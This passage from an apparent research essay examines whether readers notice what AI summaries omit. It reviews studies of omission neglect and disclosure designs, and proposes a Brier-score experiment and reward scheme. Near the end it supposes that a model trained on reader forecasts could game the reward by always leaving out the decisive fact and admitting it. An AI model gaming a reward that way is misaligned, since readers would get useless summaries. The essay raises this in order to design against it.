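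One objection is that the participants had no reason to suspect that the article was one-sided. Gehlbach and colleagues accept this but reply that people are often in the same position in real life. The objection is stronger for summaries, because everyone knows that a summary leaves things out. That knowledge might make readers warier than these participants were, although it wouldn't tell them what was missing. The participants were also open to learning more. Those asked how curious they were to read a second article gave an average of 70 out of 100.

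Even readers who notice a gap may not become more cautious. According to Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney (2026), in *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge*, people who detect missing information often fill it in by inference, which makes them feel more confident. A 70-year-old who notices that the summary gives no ages might assume that a sleeping pill works the same way for everyone.

### The influence of AI summaries

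Experiments with AI summaries have mostly measured how much they sway people, not whether people notice what they omit. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one emphasising either benefits or harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page.

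Summaries about harms and those about benefits both moved attitudes in the expected direction by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small but noticeable effect for a short text among other search results. The summaries about harms also changed people's intentions and support for policies by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, while the ones about benefits had no clear effect on either. Putting the summary at the top of the page slightly strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or support for policies.

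The experiment compared one-sided summaries with no summary, so it can't show how much of the shift came from what the summaries included and how much from what they left out. A balanced summary of the same length would have helped to separate the two.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI summaries with customer reviews, the kind of text they summarise. The researchers asked 278 people to imagine buying a camera, a dog lead, a changing table and rubbish bags for a friend. For each product, participants read the description, then either an Amazon-style AI summary or four customer reviews, then the other, and rated the product after each step. The researchers had edited real Amazon summaries into positive and negative versions that covered the same features.

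The summaries influenced ratings much more when people read them before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the two disagreed, people moved further towards the reviews. That is reassuring, but it only helps people who go on to read the reviews, and Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center report that Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears.

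People may also underestimate how much a summary has influenced them. Participants ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had changed their ratings more than the reviews in about 27% to 28%. Wang and colleagues call this unrecognised reliance. However, they hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and helpfulness is not the same as influence, since someone could know that a summary had put them off a camera and still consider it unhelpful.

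The researchers asked people, in an optional question, whether they had all the information they needed, and coded 85.1% of the answers as yes. People had already seen a description, a summary and four reviews, so this doesn't show that a summary alone makes people feel fully informed. But the four reviews were chosen to be all positive or all negative, so they were a poor sample of what customers think.

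There is less evidence about what people learn from AI summaries. The research survey *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Etkin and others in which people with strong reading skills understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. Etkin and others suggested that the summaries had left out details needed for good comprehension. This fits the idea that omissions harm even able readers' understanding, but it doesn't show whether those readers noticed anything missing.

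### When people do notice

Omission neglect isn't universal. In *More than Meets the Eye* (1985), people judged televisions less favourably the more information was missing from the descriptions. This seems to contradict the camera experiment, but the results may differ because of what people could compare. People can notice that one television's description omits the warranty if another's includes it, but they have no such cue when they see only one description. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues also found that people made less extreme judgments when they could compare a product with another described by different features.

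In Wang and colleagues' experiment, 89.3% of participants felt they had enough information when the summary and the reviews agreed, compared with 80.6% when they conflicted. Participants who had seen positive reviews also asked for negative ones, and those who had seen negative reviews asked for positive ones. Someone who reads only one AI summary of a trial has no second source that could conflict with it and draw attention to what is missing.

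*Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* also found that people were more likely to notice omissions unprompted when they were thinking about something near rather than distant, or in concrete rather than abstract terms. The experiments did not involve AI summaries, but a 70-year-old deciding whether to take a pill tonight may likewise be more alert to gaps than someone reading the same summary out of general interest.

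### Prompts, expertise and distrust

Telling people exactly what is missing has worked well in experiments with products. In *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022), Mantel, Montag-Smit and colleagues showed 132 students an advertisement for a holiday in Cancun. It mentioned the hotel's star rating, ocean view, internet access and gym, but not the price. Half of the students had to rate the advertised features and four that were left out before saying how likely they were to choose the holiday. This drew their attention to the omissions without supplying the missing information.

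The table gives the averages, on a scale from 1 to 7, for students whom the researchers had put in a neutral mood:

| | No prompt | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of choosing the holiday | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Wish for more information | 4.5 | 5.9 |

An earlier experiment with pens and calculators gave similar results. Students in a good mood were about as cautious without the prompt as other students were with it. Mantel and colleagues think a good mood helps people notice omissions, but the groups were small, and a summary should not rely on its readers being in a good mood.

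The prompt made people more cautious but not necessarily more accurate, because the missing features could have been excellent. Similarly, a summary that listed every trivial omission might put readers off a good drug.

A milder remedy is to have people decide what matters before they read. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues found that people who first considered their criteria overweighted the information in a description less and made less extreme judgments. A 70-year-old who had written down "Is it safe at my age?" and "What are the side effects?" would have a better chance of noticing that the sleep-drug summary covers neither. Gehlbach and colleagues suggest an even simpler habit, asking oneself "do I have enough information?", but they didn't test it. The question may well be too vague to help, since their participants answered much the same one and mostly felt they had enough.

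Expertise gives readers something like a set of criteria for what a text should contain. A pharmacist knows that a trial report should give dropout rates and can notice when a summary leaves them out. The bicycle experiment weakly supports this. For AI summaries, Xu and colleagues found that people who were more familiar with an issue were less swayed by summaries of its benefits, but they found no such effect for summaries of its harms. Etkin's skilled readers were good at understanding texts in general, which is different from knowing what a particular text should contain.

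Distrust of AI probably weakens a summary's influence without removing it. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted AI less were less swayed on several measures, though not all. Wang and colleagues' participants often said they preferred human opinions ("I listen to people over AI", one wrote), but the summaries still influenced them.

It is also poorly suited to catching omissions. A distrustful reader who looked up the 11-minute figure and found it correct might trust the summary more and still not know about the dizziness.

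## Ways of showing readers what was left out

Readers of the sleep-drug summary probably won't ask about dizziness unless something on the page prompts them, such as a short notice about what the summary lacks or a layout that keeps the original report in view. The table applies six such conventions to the 12-word summary.

| Convention | What the reader would see | Added length |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage figure | "Covers 3 of the report's 10 main points." | 8 words |
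| Statement of scope | "This summary covers only how well the drug worked." | 9 words |
| Named list of omitted topics | "Not covered: who took part, side effects, who paid, how certain the result is." | 14 words |
| Warning tied to a decision | "This summary leaves out side effects. Check them before taking the drug." | 12 words |
| Links to the source | Pointing at "11 minutes faster" highlights "The average gain was 11 minutes" in the report | No words, but the report sits beside the summary |
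| Faded text | The report itself, with its less important words in grey | The whole report |

### Noticing an omission before judging it

Guidelines for AI products often advise designers to make it easy for people to dismiss or correct an AI system's choices. Glassman and colleagues point out that people can do neither until they notice a choice and have enough context to judge it. They call an interface AI-resilient if it helps people notice and judge the system's choices without much extra effort.

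They compare an omission to a genuine email that a spam filter has sent to the spam folder. The owner can see and delete junk that reaches the inbox, but an inbox with a genuine email missing looks normal, and the owner finds the mistake only by searching the spam folder. Similarly, a summary that leaves out the dizziness looks normal, and the reader finds the omission only by checking the original.

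People sometimes notice by luck that something was left out. Glassman once searched for the recommended daily dose of folate in pregnancy and got two answers that differed by a factor of ten. The difference made her open both pages, where she learned that the higher dose was only for pregnancies at higher risk of a certain birth defect. In her search about twins, by contrast, Google showed two answers with identical figures, which seemed to confirm each other but came from the same page.

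A disclosure convention should make readers aware of a particular gap and help them decide whether it matters. Listing "side effects" as an omitted topic makes readers aware of the gap, but to decide whether it matters, they need something like the dropout figures (14% against 3%) or a quick way to find them.

### Short notices

A coverage figure shows how much is missing but not what is missing. A different summary that included the dizziness and the lack of anyone over 65, but not the benefit, would also cover three of the ten points and carry the same notice. The figure also depends on how someone divides the report into points, and even an excellent summary of a very long document will have a low figure. Readers may misunderstand it, as they did confidence percentages on chatbot answers, and some would probably read "3 of 10" as a low score for accuracy.

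A statement of scope is easier to get right because the system only has to describe what it wrote, so the statement can be accurate even when the system has overlooked something important. But readers have to work out for themselves what was left out. "This summary covers only how well the drug worked" would help a pharmacist, who knows what else a trial report contains, more than someone who has never read one. A vague statement such as "This summary covers the main findings" could mislead readers into thinking that nothing important is missing.

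A list of omitted topics shows readers what is missing from a summary. The four topics in the table cover all seven points that the sleep-drug summary omits. The closest evidence that such lists change what people do comes from the holiday advertisement experiment, in which students became more cautious once they had to consider the missing features. The main drawback is that a system must first find the omissions, and omission detectors still miss some and raise false alarms.

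Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a tool that produces a more detailed list. A deposition is a witness's sworn testimony before a trial, and the nine transcripts they used averaged about 3,760 lines. The tool works in three steps:

1. A language model extracts the key facts from the transcript, each with its page and line numbers.
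2. A model checks the summary for each fact and rates it as fully present, partly present or missing.
3. The lawyer sees the missing and partial facts, can click through to the testimony behind each one, and decides which to add.

The tool can also show two AI summaries of the same deposition side by side. It highlights shared facts in green, highlights facts found in only one summary in blue or yellow, and lists facts missing from both. This is promising because people notice a missing detail more easily when they have something to compare.

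Farzi and colleagues demonstrated the tool but report no user study, so nobody knows whether it helps lawyers find omissions faster or leads them to overlook facts that the model didn't extract. The tool is meant for someone who will edit the summary. Most readers wouldn't work through dozens of missing facts, so a list for them would need to group the facts by topic.

A system can tie a warning to the reader's decision by pointing out the omission most likely to matter and saying what to do about it. This would suit the 70-year-old well, but the system has to guess what decision the reader faces. A warning about side effects wouldn't help a journalist investigating drug companies, who would need to know that the maker paid for the trial. Glassman and colleagues argue that a system often can't observe a reader's goals and circumstances, and that describing them would take effort from the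 reader. Such warnings therefore seem most useful where the decision is easy to predict, as with a summary of a drug label or of a contract awaiting signature. Readers may also take a single warning to mean that the summary is otherwise complete.

### Links from the summary to the source

In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tested a display that puts an AI summary beside its source. When readers point at a phrase in the summary, the display highlights the matching passage in the source. GPT-4 wrote the summaries, split them into small claims and matched each claim to a passage.

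The researchers recruited 21 people, mostly from a hospital's patient and family council, and analysed the results of the 20 who finished. Their median age was about 60. Each person answered eight questions about medical notes, half with links and half without. Four questions concerned summaries in which GPT-4 had contradicted the note or made claims it didn't support, and the other four concerned summaries that doctors had checked.

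When the summary contained an error, people gave the right answer 70% of the time with links and 12.5% without. With links, they also answered faster, taking 1.8 minutes on average instead of 2.9. For the checked summaries, they were right 90% of the time with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People were about equally confident with and without links, so those without links had little idea how often the faulty summaries had misled them.

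This is a large effect, but the researchers wrote tricky questions that depended on the errors. In a separate check of 34 GPT-4 summaries, experts found three with fabrications and three that went beyond the note, so readers would normally see fewer errors than in the test. The notes were also only about 300 words long. A link into a 40-page report would still save time, but the reader might need to read several pages around the passage to understand it.

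The experiment didn't cover omissions, and there is good reason to expect links to help less with those. A link from an incorrect phrase in the summary can take the reader to the evidence against it, but omitted information has no phrase to link from. As Karkehabadi and colleagues put it, an omitted fact leaves nothing in the output to verify. Two of Kambhamettu and colleagues' participants ran into this problem when they wanted help with passages in the notes that the summary didn't address.

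In the sleep-drug summary, links would probably reveal some losses:

| Phrase in the summary | Linked passage | What the reader could discover |
|---|---|---|
| "helps" | "may shorten the time to fall asleep" | The report was less certain |
| "people" | "240 adults aged 18 to 40 took part" | The trial didn't include older people |
| "11 minutes faster" | "The average gain was 11 minutes" | The figure is right |
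| No phrase | "14% of those on the drug left because of dizziness" | Nothing |

Links can therefore lead readers to an omitted detail that qualifies something in the summary, such as the age range of the "people" it mentions, if the system links that word. They can't lead readers to an omission on a separate topic, though readers may still notice one near a highlighted passage, as Glassman did after following a link about twins.

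Links may even make omissions worse. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that readers with an index to the source may be less inclined to read all of it. Some links are also wrong, which can make an unsupported claim look well supported. Of 159 links that doctors checked, 129 were fully correct, 18 joined passages with slightly different meanings and 12 were incorrect.

Another feature of the display could help more with omissions. Holding down a key highlights every source passage that the summary uses, so the unhighlighted passages are the ones it left out. In the sleep-drug report, three of the ten points would be highlighted. The researchers didn't test this feature separately. It would be most practical with short sources, where readers can see all the unhighlighted passages at once.

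### Fading the less important words

Another approach is to do without a summary. Gu, Arawjo and colleagues (2024), in *An AI-Resilient Text Rendering Technique for Reading and Skimming Documents*, keep every word of the original but print the less important ones in grey. Part of the sleep-drug report might look like this, with bold for black text and plain type for grey:

> **The drug may shorten the time to fall asleep. The average reduction was 11 minutes.** The 95% interval was 2 to 20 minutes. The trial included nobody over 65. **14%** of those on the drug **left the trial because of dizziness**, against 3% of those on placebo.

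The system chooses which words to fade by prompting GPT-4 to delete those that add little to a paragraph, without adding or changing any. It generates eight versions and keeps the best, judged by closeness in meaning, length, grammar and how little GPT-4 reworded. It then shortens that version in the same way, and repeats this until GPT-4 finds nothing more to cut. The words deleted first appear in the palest grey, and those that survived every round stay black. The black words still form grammatical sentences, so people can skim them easily.

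Gu and colleagues ran two studies, each with 18 people from a university, using passages of about 450 words from the GRE, an American exam for graduate school applicants. In the main study, people scored significantly higher on four questions about each passage when they read it with the unimportant words faded than when they read it as plain text. They also finished faster, in 8 minutes 7 seconds instead of 9 minutes 15 seconds. When the display faded common words instead, people scored worse than with plain text, so the benefit depends on which words are faded.

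The first study, in which a person checked GPT-4's choices, also tested a version with a slider that let readers hide the grey words. Compared with plain text, the slider version raised scores on four questions by about three quarters of a question, while ordinary fading raised them by about half a question, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Gu and colleagues still dropped the slider, partly because only ordinary fading made people significantly faster. They also argue that readers can't notice a wrongly hidden word. This makes sense, but neither study tested whether readers notice when the AI system fades an important point. One participant complained that the display greyed out useful linking words, so readers can at least see such choices and object to them.

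Neither study compared fading with an AI summary. Fading saved readers only about 12% of their time, whereas the 12-word sleep-drug summary takes a few seconds to read. Fading is therefore an alternative for people who were going to read the document anyway. The 70-year-old might also find pale grey text hard to read. One participant did, although nobody in the main study was over 44, and the researchers acknowledge the problem for people with poor eyesight.

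Lawyers are a demanding audience for this method because one small word can change an obligation. For *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals and showed them the display. Ten said they preferred it to AI summaries, and four preferred the summaries. One of the ten said of AI summaries, "I don't know what got left out." But several interviewees worried that the display would fade words such as "at least", or blur the difference between "must" and "may". One called the display totally useless because lawyers have to read every word.

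These are opinions about a demonstration, and one of the two lead interviewers had helped to design the display. The example text came from computing research, not law. Still, the worry about small words is reasonable. The grammar rule would probably protect "may" in the sleep-drug report, because "The drug shorten the time" isn't grammatical, but it wouldn't protect "preliminary" in "a preliminary result". A designer could add a rule that hedges and limits always stay black.

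### A map for summaries of many documents

When a summary draws on dozens of documents, readers can't easily search the sources for what it left out. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places the documents on a map. In one layout, documents on similar topics sit close together, and each sentence of the summary appears near the documents that support it. A cluster of documents with no sentence nearby may cover a topic that the summary missed.

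They demonstrate this with 60 news articles, half about business and half about science. On the map, the summary's sentences cluster around the business articles, and none appear near a group of 26 articles on topics such as dark matter. The example shows how the map could work, but it is only a walkthrough by the map's designers.

They also ran an experiment in which 18 people did ten tasks with each of three layouts, using a different set of 60 articles each time. The layouts were a plain list modelled on tools such as Google's NotebookLM, the topic map, and an arrangement of documents by how they related to the summary. All three had the same links to evidence.

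| Layout | Average score out of 10 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| List | 6.33 | 12.3 minutes |
| Map by topic | 8.61 | 10.7 minutes |
| Map by relation to the summary | 8.61 | 8.2 minutes |

The maps helped most when people had to identify the topics in the collection or estimate how many documents discussed one, raising the share of right answers by 56 to 78 percentage points. They made little difference when people had to find contradicted or unsupported claims, presumably because the links already helped with that. So the maps gave people a better overview of the sources, which they would need to find a missing topic. But no task directly tested whether they could tell what the summary had left out, and each collection mixed two quite different subjects, which made the topics easier to tell apart.

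A map that clusters source material by topic would be no use for a single trial report. With 60 reports on sleeping pills, it might show that a summary left out a group of studies about falls among older people. It probably wouldn't show that the summary left out dizziness if each report mentioned it in only one line, because those lines wouldn't form a cluster.

### What products show now

Apple's iPhone software has the best-known labels on AI summaries. Its AI features, called Apple Intelligence, can combine several notifications into one short text. After the BBC reported that Apple Intelligence had produced false headlines from BBC stories, Apple promised to make clearer which texts were summaries, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Update Will Add Clarification to Prevent Fake Headline Confusion* (2025). Ten days later, MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification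 Summaries for News* (2025) reported that Apple had switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps, put the remaining summaries in italics, and added a warning about errors to the settings.

News summaries returned later that year in iOS 26. 9to5Mac describes a footer on each one, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", and a red warning that appears when someone first turns the feature on for news. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* quotes the warning, "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information", and reports that no other category had one in the test version. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* also mentions a special symbol beside each summary. Apple has since moved to iOS 27, which brought a new generation of Apple Intelligence (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple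 Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27*), so the news labels may have changed.

The footer is useful because it tells people that the publisher didn't write the text. But the iOS 26 notices cover changed meaning, not omissions. They also look the same on good and bad summaries, and the fullest warning appears at set-up, perhaps months before someone reads a misleading headline. Wang and colleagues doubt that making people more sceptical would help much, because scepticism didn't protect their participants.

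Search engines rely more on links. In *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026) note that Google, Bing and the academic tool Scopus AI link their AI overviews to the pages they cite. These links usually help readers check a claim, but numbering them to match the list of results can also help readers spot omissions. Schott and colleagues added AI summaries of the top five results to a search engine for social scientists, and told the model to mention every result and cite it by its number in the list. When they checked ten summaries by GPT-4o mini, they found two cases where it had left out a result. A reader who saw citations only for results 1 to 4 could notice from the numbering that result 5 was missing.

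The 30 people who tried the search engine rarely expanded the summaries to read them in full. If other readers behave the same way, they will probably be just as unlikely to open a list of what a summary leaves out, so important omissions should be visible without a click.

### A list of omissions is itself a summary

One objection to a named list of what a summary lacks is that the list can leave things out too, so readers would then need a list of its omissions. Glassman and colleagues raise a similar difficulty about using a second AI system to point out the first one's mistakes. The second system may help people catch more mistakes, but they still have to check it, because it can be confidently wrong.

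The list doesn't have to be complete to be useful, though. If 30% of trial reports contain a serious harm and summaries mention it half the time, a report whose summary mentions no harm still has an 18% chance of containing one. If a list caught 80% of the harms that summaries miss and never raised a false alarm, only 10% of harms would go unmentioned, and the chance of a harm when neither the summary nor the list mentioned one would fall to about 4%. The 80% may be optimistic when the same model writes both texts, because it could omit the same harm from both.

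The list can also be much simpler than the summary, since it only has to name kinds of content and what is at stake. Naming "side effects" doesn't require the system to explain the dizziness correctly. For common types of document, the kinds could be the same every time:

- Who took part: not covered
- Benefits: covered
- Side effects: not covered
- Who paid: not covered
- How certain the result is: not covered

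With a fixed form, readers would notice a missing line for side effects, much as they would notice a missing number in a list of search results. This largely answers the objection for the kinds of content on the form, but not for anything the form's designers never thought of, such as a factory fault that spoiled half the pills. The system could also wrongly mark side effects as "covered" because the summary mentions that some participants left early.

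Broad labels for omitted topics hide how serious an omission is. "Side effects: not covered" would be equally true of a dry mouth and a heart attack, and readers who saw it on every summary would soon ignore it. Labels therefore need to include the stakes as well. "Side effects, which led 14% to stop" gives readers a reason to look further in seven words.

### Whether disclosure defeats brevity

A list of omitted topics grows more slowly than the text it describes, so it adds proportionally less to longer summaries. The 14-word list would more than double the length of the sleep-drug summary, which may frustrate people who read summaries to save time. The same list would make a 150-word summary, about the length of those in Kambhamettu and colleagues' study, only 9% longer. Phone notifications may have no room for a list at all. A short link to the full story is probably the best option there,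 and some documents may be too important to summarise in one line.

A notice also takes up space that could hold the missing information itself. The warning about side effects is 12 words long, and so is "14% on the drug left because of dizziness, against 3% on placebo", which is much more informative. When one omission clearly matters, the system should include the missing fact instead. When several omissions might matter to different readers, a list of the omitted topics makes more sense. Restoring all seven missing points would take 57 words, about four times as many as naming their topics.

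Better still, a system could rewrite the summary: "In adults aged 18 to 40, the drug may cut the time to fall asleep by 11 minutes, but 14% quit because of dizziness, against 3% on placebo." This version has 28 words, two more than the original summary with its list. It leaves out the length of the trial, which matters less to the 70-year-old, and would still have room for "Not covered: who paid".

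## How to test whether a disclosure convention works

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests whether an omission notice, such as "Not covered: who paid", makes readers' beliefs more accurate. Such an experiment would compare people who read AI summaries with the notice to people who read them without it. The closest evidence is the holiday advertisement study, in which students became more cautious after rating features the advertisement left out.

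Researchers who build text-generating systems have also paid little attention to omissions. Reiter (2026), in *Don't ignore omissions*, searched the papers from two big 2025 language technology conferences. At one, 96 papers mentioned hallucination and none mentioned omission. At the other, the counts were 64 and one. The imbalance is striking, although a quick keyword search will have missed papers that use words like "completeness", and several studies of omissions have come out since.

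### An experiment on readers' beliefs

To find out whether a signal makes readers wary of the right summaries, researchers can ask them what they expect to find in the source and then have them look:

1. Each reader takes on a decision, such as whether a 70-year-old who sleeps badly should take the new drug, ask a doctor first or leave it alone.
2. The reader sees AI summaries of several sources. Every group gets the same summaries, but chance decides whether a reader sees them with no signal, a generic disclaimer or a specific notice such as "Not covered: side effects".
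3. For each summary, the reader makes the decision and states the probability that the source contains something that would change it.
4. The reader can then open the source or move on, and the software records which.
5. After the last summary, the reader reads all the sources in full and decides again.

If a reader's decision changes after reading the source, the source contained something decisive for that reader. *Automatic text summarization* (2019), a survey of the field, describes a similar measure from 2005 called Relevance-Prediction, which compares a person's judgment from a summary with the same person's judgment from the full text rather than with an official right answer. This test adds the forecast, which shows whether readers knew they were missing something.

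The compulsory reading has to come at the end. Otherwise readers would learn how often the summaries are inadequate, which ordinary readers seldom find out, and even the group with no signal would become more suspicious.

People also change their minds for no good reason. To estimate how often, researchers could have some readers decide twice from the same text. Conversely, a reader who has just estimated a 10% chance of changing their decision may stick to it to seem consistent. Researchers could check for this by having a separate group decide from the source alone.

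Asking readers about omissions also draws their attention to them, much as the rating task did for the students. This would make all the groups warier than usual, which could hide part of a notice's effect. Researchers should therefore have some readers make the decision without stating a probability, to see whether the notice still changes what they do.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts in 1950 that suits this experiment. It is the mean squared error of the stated probabilities:

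Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability the reader stated for summary i, and oᵢ is 1 if reading the source changed the decision and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the 70-year-old says 20% and then changes the decision after reading about the dizziness, the score for that summary is (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64.

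Readers can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the true chance is q and the reader says p, the expected score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This score is lowest when p equals q, so readers do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Another such rule uses the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to what happened, but it becomes infinite if that probability was 0%. For this reason, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) decided against using it to evaluate readers in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*.

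### A worked case

Suppose that 40 out of 100 summaries omit a decisive fact, and that three groups of readers respond as follows:

| Signal | Probability readers state | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% every time | 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.2² | 0.280 |
| Generic disclaimer | 40% every time | 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² | 0.240 |
| Specific notice | 70% for the 40, 20% for the rest | 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² | 0.060 |

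Readers with the disclaimer and readers with the specific notice have the same average belief, 40%, which is also the true rate. Only readers with the specific notice know which summaries to check, but the two signals would look equally good in a study that reported only averages.

The score can be split into parts that show where the difference comes from. Put all the summaries that got the same stated probability into one group. For group k, let wₖ be its share of all the summaries, pₖ the stated probability and oₖ the share that really did omit a decisive fact. If ō is the overall share, then:

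Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

| Signal | Calibration error, Σ wₖ(pₖ − oₖ)² | Discrimination, Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² | Base rate, ō(1 − ō) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.280 |
| Generic disclaimer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.240 |
| Specific notice | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.060 |

Readers with the specific notice are the worst calibrated. They estimate a 70% chance of a decisive omission for summaries that always have one and a 20% chance for summaries that never do. They still have by far the best score because they can tell the two kinds of summary apart. If a study measured only calibration, its results would favor the generic disclaimer.

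This example assumes a perfect detector triggers the specific notice, but no detector is perfect. Suppose the detector catches 30 of the 40 omissions and raises 15 false alarms among the other 60 summaries. If readers still put the chance of an omission at 70% when they see a notice and 20% when they don't, they score about 0.183, still comfortably better than with the disclaimer.

A weak detector loses this advantage. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models that check AI-written clinical notes. One judge had instructions not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that line didn't help, and telling the judge to report omissions raised its score on omissions only to 0.556, where 0.5 is guessing. The same judge scored 0.89 on content that was present. A detector that caught half the omissions and wrongly flagged 40% of the complete summaries would be about that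 weak. Readers who believed it would score 0.278, hardly better than with no signal and worse than with the disclaimer.

### Decisions, time and opened sources

More accurate beliefs are useful only if they lead to better decisions at a reasonable cost. Suppose it takes 10 minutes to read a source, and missing a decisive fact is as bad as losing 40 minutes. A sensible reader then opens the source whenever the chance of an omission is above 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. In the worked case, this leads to:

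| Signal | Sources opened | Decisive facts missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 1,600 minutes |
| Generic disclaimer | 100 | 0 | 1,000 minutes |
| Specific notice | 40 | 0 | 400 minutes |

The disclaimer helps here, but only because its readers stop relying on summaries and read everything. If a missed fact wastes 20 minutes instead of 40, the threshold rises to 50%. Readers with the disclaimer then open nothing and do no better than readers with no signal. The value of a signal depends on the stakes, so a test should include both trivial and serious decisions.

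Real readers won't follow such a rule exactly, so researchers need to record what readers decide, how long they take and which sources they open. *Is Summary Useful or Not?* (2023) set a precedent by measuring how quickly and correctly people answered questions, classified articles and compared articles using either summaries or the full text.

Questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing what people do. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 94.7% said they checked chatbot answers some of the time, but that is weak evidence of how often they open a source when it matters. People can also misjudge what influenced them, as Wang and colleagues found with shoppers.

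A signal that helps readers in one sitting may stop helping once they get used to it and no longer notice it. To test this, a company could randomly assign users of a real product to different signals for, say, eight weeks, and compare their Brier scores in the first and last weeks. It would have to pay users to read the sources of a random sample of summaries, because if it relied on the sources they chose to open, it would learn about omissions mainly where they were already suspicious.

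The trial should also start with new users, because early impressions can persist. *Rel-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang et al., 2024) cites earlier experiments in which people who had used an overconfident system made poor decisions about when to rely on it, even after it had become well calibrated.

### Training a model on readers' forecasts

Band and colleagues used readers' forecasts to train a model as well as to test it. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated predictions about related questions. Their example is a doctor who reads an AI-written note about a patient and then judges how likely each diagnosis is. When doctors who read such notes give a diagnosis a 60% chance, it should be correct 60% of the time, whatever words the notes used.

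They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages:

1. The model wrote several paragraphs on the same topic. A second model merged them into one paragraph that expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often. The researchers then trained the first model to write like the merged paragraphs.
2. The model wrote new paragraphs, and a simulated reader used each one to predict the answer to a related trivia question. The more probability the reader gave to the right answer, the larger the model's reward.

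The researchers then gave the finished models' paragraphs to human readers. Calibration error here is the average gap between readers' confidence in their favourite answer and how often it was right:

| Training | Readers' answers correct | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy only | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| Stage 1 | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Stages 1 and 2 | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Readers' confidence was off by about 12 percentage points instead of 40, with no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from stage 1, before any reader's forecasts were used. The improvement only partly carried over to harder subjects. On biomedical questions, with simulated readers, the error was 0.342 after both stages, compared with 0.620 after training for accuracy only. Also, many of the model's hedges were plain percentages, which are easier to interpret than "likely".

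Band and colleagues also checked whether their model conveyed only its average accuracy in every paragraph, as the generic disclaimer does in the worked case. The model passed this check because readers' confidence varied widely and mostly matched how often they were right.

This work concerned false claims, not omissions. A developer could adapt it by having readers estimate the probability that the source would change their decision, and rewarding the model when their estimates have a low Brier score. But a model that always left out the decisive fact and always admitted it would get a perfect score of 0 for useless summaries, because readers would say 100% and be right every time.

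The reward therefore has to depend on the summary's quality too. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) does something similar for a model's confidence in its own answers. The model gets 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty for misplaced confidence. If the penalty is the squared error, a right answer given with full confidence scores 1, and a wrong answer given with no confidence scores 0. Admitting failure therefore scores better than bluffing, but never as well as a confident right answer. For summaries, the model could get the point when a reader makes a good decision from the summary alone. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) uses the same method but still relies on the model's stated confidence, so using readers' forecasts about omissions remains untried.

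### Measuring reliance with a game

Readers may say a claim is 70% likely to be true and then act as if they had said 20%. Zhou and colleagues use a trivia game to measure what people do. A player sees a question and the beginning of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but never the answer. The player can rely on the agent, gaining points if it is right and losing points if it is wrong, or look up the answer later for no points. Each experiment had 50 players, and the points didn't affect their pay.

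The effect of a hedge depended on its context. One agent used only strong and moderate expressions of confidence, and another used only moderate and weak ones. Players relied on the moderate phrases, such as "I'm pretty sure it's...", about five percentage points less often when the more confident agent used them. They also relied on moderate phrases in 58% to 60% of maths questions, compared with 50% to 53% of questions about law, religion and philosophy. Opening with "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by almost three percentage points, even though it carries no information about the answer.

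A notice such as "Not covered: side effects" could likewise alarm readers who rarely see such notices and mean little to those who see one on most summaries. Researchers should therefore test a signal among the mix of summaries readers would see in practice. They could also borrow the game, letting readers either act on a summary or give up a few points to open the source. Zhou and colleagues tested only Americans, in English, with single questions, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to summaries.

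### Disputed importance

People may disagree about which omissions matter. Lin and colleagues counted a possible omission if at least one of their two clinicians confirmed it. The proposed experiment doesn't need an agreed list of important facts, because each reader's second decision shows whether the omissions mattered to that reader.

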